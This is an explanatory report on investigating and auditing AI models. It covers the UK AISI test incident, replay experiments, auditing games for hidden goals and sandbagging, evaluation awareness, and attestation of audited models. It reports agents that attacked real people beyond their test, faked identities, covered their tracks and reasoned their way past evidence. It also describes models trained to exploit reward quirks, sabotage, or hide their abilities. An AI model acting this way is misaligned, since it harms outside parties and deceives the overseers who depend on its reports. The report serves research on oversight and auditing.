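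The agents did little to disguise their chains of thought, even though anyone with the full transcript could read them. This let the investigators draw some conclusions about motive, but future agents may disguise their reasoning more.

### A British test reaches a real project

On 28 July, UK AISI was running more hacking exercises on simulated networks when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

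In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

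AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had recognised the maintainer as a real person. The model's reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information about the target should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident.

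### Replaying the incident with different evidence

During a long task, an agent accumulates more text than the model can take in at once, so the software replaces the older text with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

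Because nothing else in the situation changes, the investigators can attribute a consistent change in behaviour to the edit. They have to run each version many times, since a model may act differently from one run to the next. Air-accident investigators can use flight simulators, but they cannot change one instrument and have the same crew repeat the flight with no memory of the crash.

After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An explicit ban therefore affected the model much more than evidence that it would hurt someone, and an honest mistake about the maintainer is a poor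 explanation for the attack.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. The evidence for that explanation is indirect because it relies on the model's own answers and written reasoning.

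Anthropic had already learned to be careful with such evidence. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during tests that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. It said then that Claude appeared to have attacked because it believed the targets were simulated. In September, after replaying the incidents, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

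Replays also cast doubt on a more reassuring case. An internal Anthropic model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. When the researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The good outcome may therefore have been partly luck, which nobody could have seen from the original run.

### The same temptation in a hundred invented scenarios

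Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
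|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might well attack in an easier setting or with greater skill. An auditor who reported only the rates would miss this difference.

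The simulation also made some results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fake, and it may act differently on a real network. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced biased reasoning in these models, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models more often recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct.

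### When the test causes the accident

The OpenAI and AISI incidents, like those Anthropic disclosed, happened during tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers had switched off the filters and set difficult tasks to see the most a model could do. These choices make a test more informative but also more dangerous.

UK AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. But UK AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly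 enough, even though an unchanged test can become dangerous as models improve.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

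Test environments can be less isolated than developers intend or believe. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, and Anthropic told the models in prompts that they had no internet access when they did. Before each test, someone should try to break out of the environment from the inside. Tighter containment has drawbacks, though. A closed network is less like the conditions of a real attack, and the lack of an internet connection may suggest to the model that it is being tested.

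Outside testers can therefore create risks too. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. A developer has good reason to insist on this, but it also gives the developer another condition to impose on its auditors.

Earlier accidents may have gone unnoticed. AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. The company found the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside investigation can itself be useful,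 because it makes the company put its records in order.

### What air-accident investigators can do

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is a federal agency, independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator. It decides what to examine and has legal powers to obtain evidence. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts who help establish the facts, but the board writes its own conclusions and can publish them without the companies' approval. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

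The Hugging Face investigators had none of these powers. OpenAI chose the dates and questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the report. Critics objected to the small team, the narrow period and the lack of access to the main model. Some argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could withhold access next time if it disliked the result.

METR addressed this concern in its report. It wanted to avoid discouraging voluntary disclosure, because companies may stop inviting outside investigators if disclosure harms them too much. It admitted that this aim affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions on the seven questions. It also credited OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

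METR had accepted a similar trade-off in its Frontier Risk Report, and it makes sense as long as investigations are voluntary. But readers cannot tell which judgements METR softened, and a company with the most to hide can still refuse to let investigators in. Aviation depends much less on goodwill, because airlines cannot refuse an investigation and protection from lawsuits makes it less risky to be candid.

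The British case had a different weakness. AISI investigated a failed test that it had run itself, as if an airline had investigated its own crash. Anthropic, which made the model, analysed the incident separately and exchanged findings with AISI. Both published facts that reflected badly on them, which is some evidence of good faith. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which could catch mistakes that both organisations made.

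### Looking for causes in training

Replays can show what triggers a behaviour, but not why training produced a model that reacts that way. METR proposed in July that companies should log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's remedy would remove the cause.

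Investigators would need to run every model involved, recreate the situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could first establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face investigation was a narrower one. AISI could run Mythos 5 but knew little about its training, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not test their suspicion that the model had been rewarded too strongly for finishing tasks.

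Anthropic could examine the training itself to look for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of this reasoning in the model's practice runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the bias, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and to give METR transcripts from before and after the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

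## Auditing a model that may conceal something

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack and the UK incident knew that something had gone wrong. An auditor who finds no problems in a model before release cannot tell whether there are none or the audit missed them. This doubt is greatest when the model may be hiding something, because most of the auditor's evidence comes from the model's own answers.

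In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a hidden property, such as a secret goal, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the property is. Because the organisers know the property, they can score the investigating teams' conclusions. They can also measure how much a particular tool helps by repeating the game with and without it.

### The hidden goal and the four teams

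*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers based the planted goal on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would like. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models have quirks, and a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

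Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents they wrote describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to deny doing so. The odd recipes were easy to notice, but to win, an auditing team had to discover that the model was trying to please its reward model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version also exploited quirks that its training data described but that it was never trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just individual habits.

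Three of the four teams in the original game had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden goal. They searched the training data, tricked the model into revealing information, and examined its internal workings with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send requests, roughly as a customer can, and did not find the goal.

The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it comes from a small experiment. With only one team in the restricted group, nobody can separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck. Searching the training data also had an unusual advantage because the data included documents describing the quirks. A goal that arose by accident might not be described there.

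### Sparse autoencoders and other ways in

As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom means much, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that describes the same list in more readable terms. It has a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and has to rebuild the list from only a few of them:

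activations ≈ *s*₁ × feature₁ + *s*₂ × feature₂ + …, where almost every strength *s* is zero.

Because the network can use only a few features at once, many of them come to represent something a person can recognise, such as chemistry or apologies. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor can then check which features are active when the model does something odd.

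In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or urged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents about the quirks. This link between seemingly unrelated habits would have been a valuable clue. But in ordinary Llama the same feature responded mostly to technical writing, so auditors could not have learned the goal from its label. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

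The tricks exploited a gap in the model's training. It had learned to keep the secret when answering as an assistant, so auditors asked it to write the user's next message instead, or to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original game, the first trick revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Even 1.2% is useful, because an auditor who takes a hundred samples has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one that reveals something (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). Both tricks almost completely failed on the rebuilt model, which was trained in a different way not to confess.

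### Automated auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three auditing agents. The first, an investigator with many of the human teams' tools, found the goal planted by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early theory and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

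The second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them. The investigator's scores may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent.

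In October 2025 Anthropic released a free tool called Petri that does similar work. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer", and Petri generates the setting, simulates the user and the tools, and scores the resulting conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* justifies automating this on the grounds that someone who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

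### From a clue to a conclusion

An auditor's performance in a game with one model is weak evidence of how it would do on another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train each version not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

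| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of the answer in the model's mouth, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
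| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all, which made far more difference than the trick itself. Without the helper, agents often ignored the tool. They never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can turn up good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Some tools distracted the agents. Models adjusted towards honesty, for example, often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false reports. Agents also misread the output of other tools. One model with a planted behaviour became more excitable as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder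 picked out features about programming competitions, and agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

Tools that read the model's internal workings did worse than the best conversational ones. This weakens the simplest explanation of the four-team game, that the winning teams succeeded because they could look inside the model. But several of the conversational techniques require more control than many commercial services allow, so an auditor with a customer's account could not simply reproduce the results. A more capable agent might also make better use of the internal evidence.

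The scoring was generous because each agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Every model also had something to find. In a real audit, the model might have nothing to hide, and each wrong guess would be a false accusation.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. An automated agent based on Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and one researcher had two hours to judge all five. The researcher judged every model correctly, a result that coin flips would produce one time in 32.

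The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had usually spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence was lost in its overall summaries and average scores. In a hypothetical audit, if 20 of 2,100 conversations each score eight points higher than they otherwise would, the average rises by less than 0.08 points. The researcher succeeded by reading the worst conversations instead of relying on the averages.

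The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from the audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The experiment therefore shows that the audit can catch a model that makes little effort to conceal itself, but it provides much less evidence about whether the audit can catch a model that tries to hide.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is harder to catch than sabotage because the evidence is a wrong answer, and honest models give wrong answers too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave a team of three or four auditors five models to examine. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

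The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but also flagged all three harmless models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two of five correctly and flagged two of the three harmless ones as sandbagging. Even that score overstates their ability, because they gave the same 49% chance of sandbagging to a harmless model and to the sandbagger they had caught earlier. The pass mark for harmless models was 50%, so the first answer counted as right and the second as wrong.

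| Method | What it found |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, but a good deal in the harmless models |
| Prompting for a better performance | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Strong, correct signals for Cedar, useless results for the other sandbagger, and some false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer to the same kind of test | Full performance from both sandbaggers, but also gains in some harmless models |
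| Training the model to stop refusing | No gains in any model |
| Sparse autoencoders, tried after the game | Some suspicious features, but no agreement on whether they would have helped |

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. The auditors built theirs by telling a model to play an honest or a dishonest character and measuring how its activations differed. Probes were the best method in the first round, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on their results. Double negatives could set off the probes, and the auditors had no good way to correct for this.

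Prompting mostly misled the auditors. They tried sixteen instructions, including Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would suddenly improve when given an irrelevant prompt, but harmless models improved too. One model they flagged throughout was a copy of the weak model they were using as an honest comparison, padded to look larger. They became suspicious because it performed worse than they expected of a large model.

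The method's false-alarm rate could be well below 100%, even though it flagged all three harmless models. A method that wrongly flags 37% of harmless models would flag all three 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The red team had also chosen harmless models that were likely to trigger false alarms. In an easier practice game, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

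But even a modest false-alarm rate is a serious problem for a certifier if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that one model in 100 sandbags, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 that sandbag and 99 that don't, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that auditors should concentrate on removing underperformance instead of proving that it is deliberate. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can write attack code can train it briefly on a correct example and then measure its ability, without needing to know whether an earlier poor score came from deceit or bad prompting.

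Training has limits as a remedy. The model that the auditors missed in the second round sandbagged only on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking performance. The auditors ran out of time to train it on a hacking example. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, though it had been hiding only about 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was concealing. Some tasks, such as original research, have no correct answer to train on. A model that hid its ability for reasons of its own might also resist the training.

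### Models that recognise the user

A model can also mislead an auditor without a planted secret, by acting differently when it recognises the situation. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published a study of one such case, *User awareness in frontier models*. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The setup is realistic because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can show the model the user's email address.

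The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful.

With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas. With invented employees of the same organisations, the shifts were smaller but in the same direction.

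These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the typical variation between ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment and think it was almost certainly an accident of training.

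A further test compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Another model, GLM-5.2, reacted most strongly to a different set of people, so an auditor cannot draw up one list of names to avoid for all models.

Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, for example, did so in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. (Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is an exception among recent models.) A model's written reasoning is therefore becoming weaker evidence of what influenced its answer.

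The study mostly measured stated confidence, grades and replies to single requests, not sabotage or dangerous skills, and it does not show that models deceive auditors. It does identify a flaw in common test designs, which often use invented people and companies and so would miss anything a model does only for real ones. An auditor who logs in with a recognisable work address may instead see behaviour that ordinary users would not. A simple precaution is to run part of every audit under several identities and compare the results.

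### Making a test look like ordinary work

The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is a more realistic test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. With Petri's programming audits, in which the audited model had a chance to cheat, the judge chose wrongly 4.6% of the time. Supplying real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8%.

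The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less in the realistic versions. The experiment cannot show whether this is because the model's cheating does not depend on whether it suspects a test, or because the realistic versions, which the judge still identified as tests two times in three, were not realistic enough to matter.

Realistic surroundings do less to disguise a test when the event itself is unusual. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the success rate stayed near zero with real tools and instructions alone. Rewriting the story in more detail raised it to 15%, and combining that with the real tools and instructions raised it to 19.3%. The rare and serious situations that auditors most need to test are therefore also the hardest to disguise.

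Some models may not behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that reducing evaluation awareness increases misbehaviour in Claude models, but that in some other models lower awareness is associated with less worrying behaviour. An auditor therefore cannot correct for awareness by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

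Another remedy is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that models do not seem able to tell these replays from real traffic. In its study of GPT-5.4, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

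An outside auditor would have trouble replaying user conversations with a new model because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see these private conversations. OpenAI has tried using a public collection of conversations instead. Replays also cover only what people asked an earlier model. If a new model is the first that can run a business unaided, old conversations will contain few requests to do so.

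A more direct method, called steering, changes the model's internal activations. Researchers record the activations in two contrasting situations, subtract one set from the other, and add the difference back while the model is running. *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (Hua, Qin et al., 2025) applies this method to evaluation awareness. An auditor could use it to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, even when the test looks artificial.

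However, a steered model differs slightly from the model that customers will use. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions and made audits less successful. Steering against evaluation awareness might also disturb something else, so a change in behaviour would not prove that awareness had been the cause. An auditor would at least need to make unrelated changes of the same size and check that they do not have the same effect.

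Auditors may also become able to detect a suspicion that the model does not write down. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, and does not directly require them to be true or easy to understand.

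### The dispute over sampling

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks test environments can never be enough. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that having people review random samples of real use does not let anyone "anticipate new problems before they happen".

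Sampling a model's real use can show how often it already misbehaves and whether test results match that. But rare dangers may not appear in the sample, just as they may not appear in a long run of tests, and sampling finds a new kind of harm only after somebody has been exposed to it. A test can create a situation that has not yet occurred, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI's replays partly answer Steinhardt's objection, because they test a new model before its release. They do not help with new uses, which still require invented tests. So Chiodo seems right that tests alone are not enough, but Steinhardt's point matters more for dangerous capabilities, because an auditor cannot wait for a disaster to appear in a sample.

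### Planted secrets and natural ones

All the success rates from auditing games are for finding properties that were deliberately planted. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models, and it is unclear whether the planted ones are easier or harder to find.

A planted secret could be easier or harder to find than a fault that developed gradually over a long and varied training process. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, which may make a planted secret easier to find. But the sandbagging models in the British game did not have to work out when to fail, whereas a model that started sandbagging by itself might have to plan it in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

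The method used to plant a behaviour greatly affects how often audits find it. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a natural fault, so an auditor who quotes a single detection rate is relying on an untested assumption about how the fault arose.

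Failures in these games are more informative than successes. If a method misses a secret that researchers planted, an auditor has good reason not to rely on it to find similar ones. A method that finds the secret may have depended on traces that a secret that arose naturally would not leave.

Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into a state the company called "spiritual bliss". But there is no complete list of a real model's unusual behaviours, so nobody can say what share of them the agent found. Anthropic also warns against treating the failure rates from such searches as forecasts, because the searchers keep adjusting their scenarios until something interesting happens.

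Some models in *AuditBench* were trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this behaviour. Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper, exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing. Six months later, Zhong and colleagues found a close natural counterpart in ordinary models, which graded less generously for well-known AI researchers, by about a tenth of a point out of ten. Measuring this difference took 70 identities in each group and about 100 questions per identity. An agent looking for a secret it could describe in a sentence would almost certainly have missed it.

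## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

After an audit, a company can change the model itself as well as its filters and tools. It might compress the model to save money, or send some requests to a smaller one at busy times. Customers usually cannot tell, and the certificate stays the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three such changes in 2025, in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

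Unofficial resellers may not supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. On one set of medical questions, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The paper also found 187 academic papers that had used such resellers, so some published safety results may describe a different model from the one they name.

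### How a chip can vouch for a program

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor who records a model's hash can therefore recognise that model later without keeping a copy. But a company could report the right hash and run a different model, so the hash has to come from the machine running the model.

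A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can provide technical proof that a particular program or model ran as stated. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. As software loads into the enclave, the chip hashes each layer and signs the list of hashes to produce the proof, called an attestation.

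To check an attestation, an auditor first uses the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that a genuine chip signed it. The auditor then compares the hashes in the attestation with those of the expected software. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, anyone can compute the correct hashes. The auditor also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

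The auditor now has to trust the hardware instead of the company's word about what it is running. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. The protection would also fail if someone extracted the chip's secrets or found a flaw in the enclave's software.

### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

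Enclaves can also resolve an old dispute over access. Developers do not want to hand over their weights, and evaluators do not want to send over their test questions, because a developer might train on them. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried out a solution with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

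1. Each organisation put its confidential material on its own server, together with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the code for the test.
2. Both organisations read the code, along with rules on how it would use their material and who would see the result, and approved it.
3. They could check the attestation of an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, to confirm that it was running the software they expected.
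4. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, deleting whatever was left.

The pilot was tiny and used no secret material. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

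Trask and colleagues present the pilot as a trial of this joint approval, not of attestation itself. Only the researcher received the result, so outsiders got no signed certificate linking a score to particular weights. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect material they actually needed to keep secret.

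### A secret model and secret questions

Two evaluations announced in August 2026 came much closer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes these tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

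Joint approval was harder with real secrets, because the code itself can contain them. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not fully do this, because rebuilding the Gemini software from open components would have taken too much engineering work. Some code that AVERI could not inspect therefore ran alongside its questions, with AVERI's knowledge and consent.

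Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the user, is weaker when the cloud provider is also the developer being tested. The evaluators had better protection than a promise not to keep their questions, but they still had to trust Google. The 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues discloses these weaknesses. It demonstrates the method but reports no scores, so it gives no evidence about how safe Gemini is.

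### From a signed score to a running service

Neither pilot covered what customers use afterwards. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does:

1. The developer loads a model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and data. The enclave hashes all of them.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
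3. When a customer later uses the service, another enclave hashes the model it has loaded and refuses to run if the hash does not match the log.
4. The customer gets each answer with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

The researchers built a prototype with a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. Amazon's enclaves had no AI chips, so the team ran a compressed version of the model on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost with the uncompressed model on an AI chip outside an enclave. The move to ordinary processors accounted for more of this increase than the enclave, which roughly doubled the cost from $2.61.

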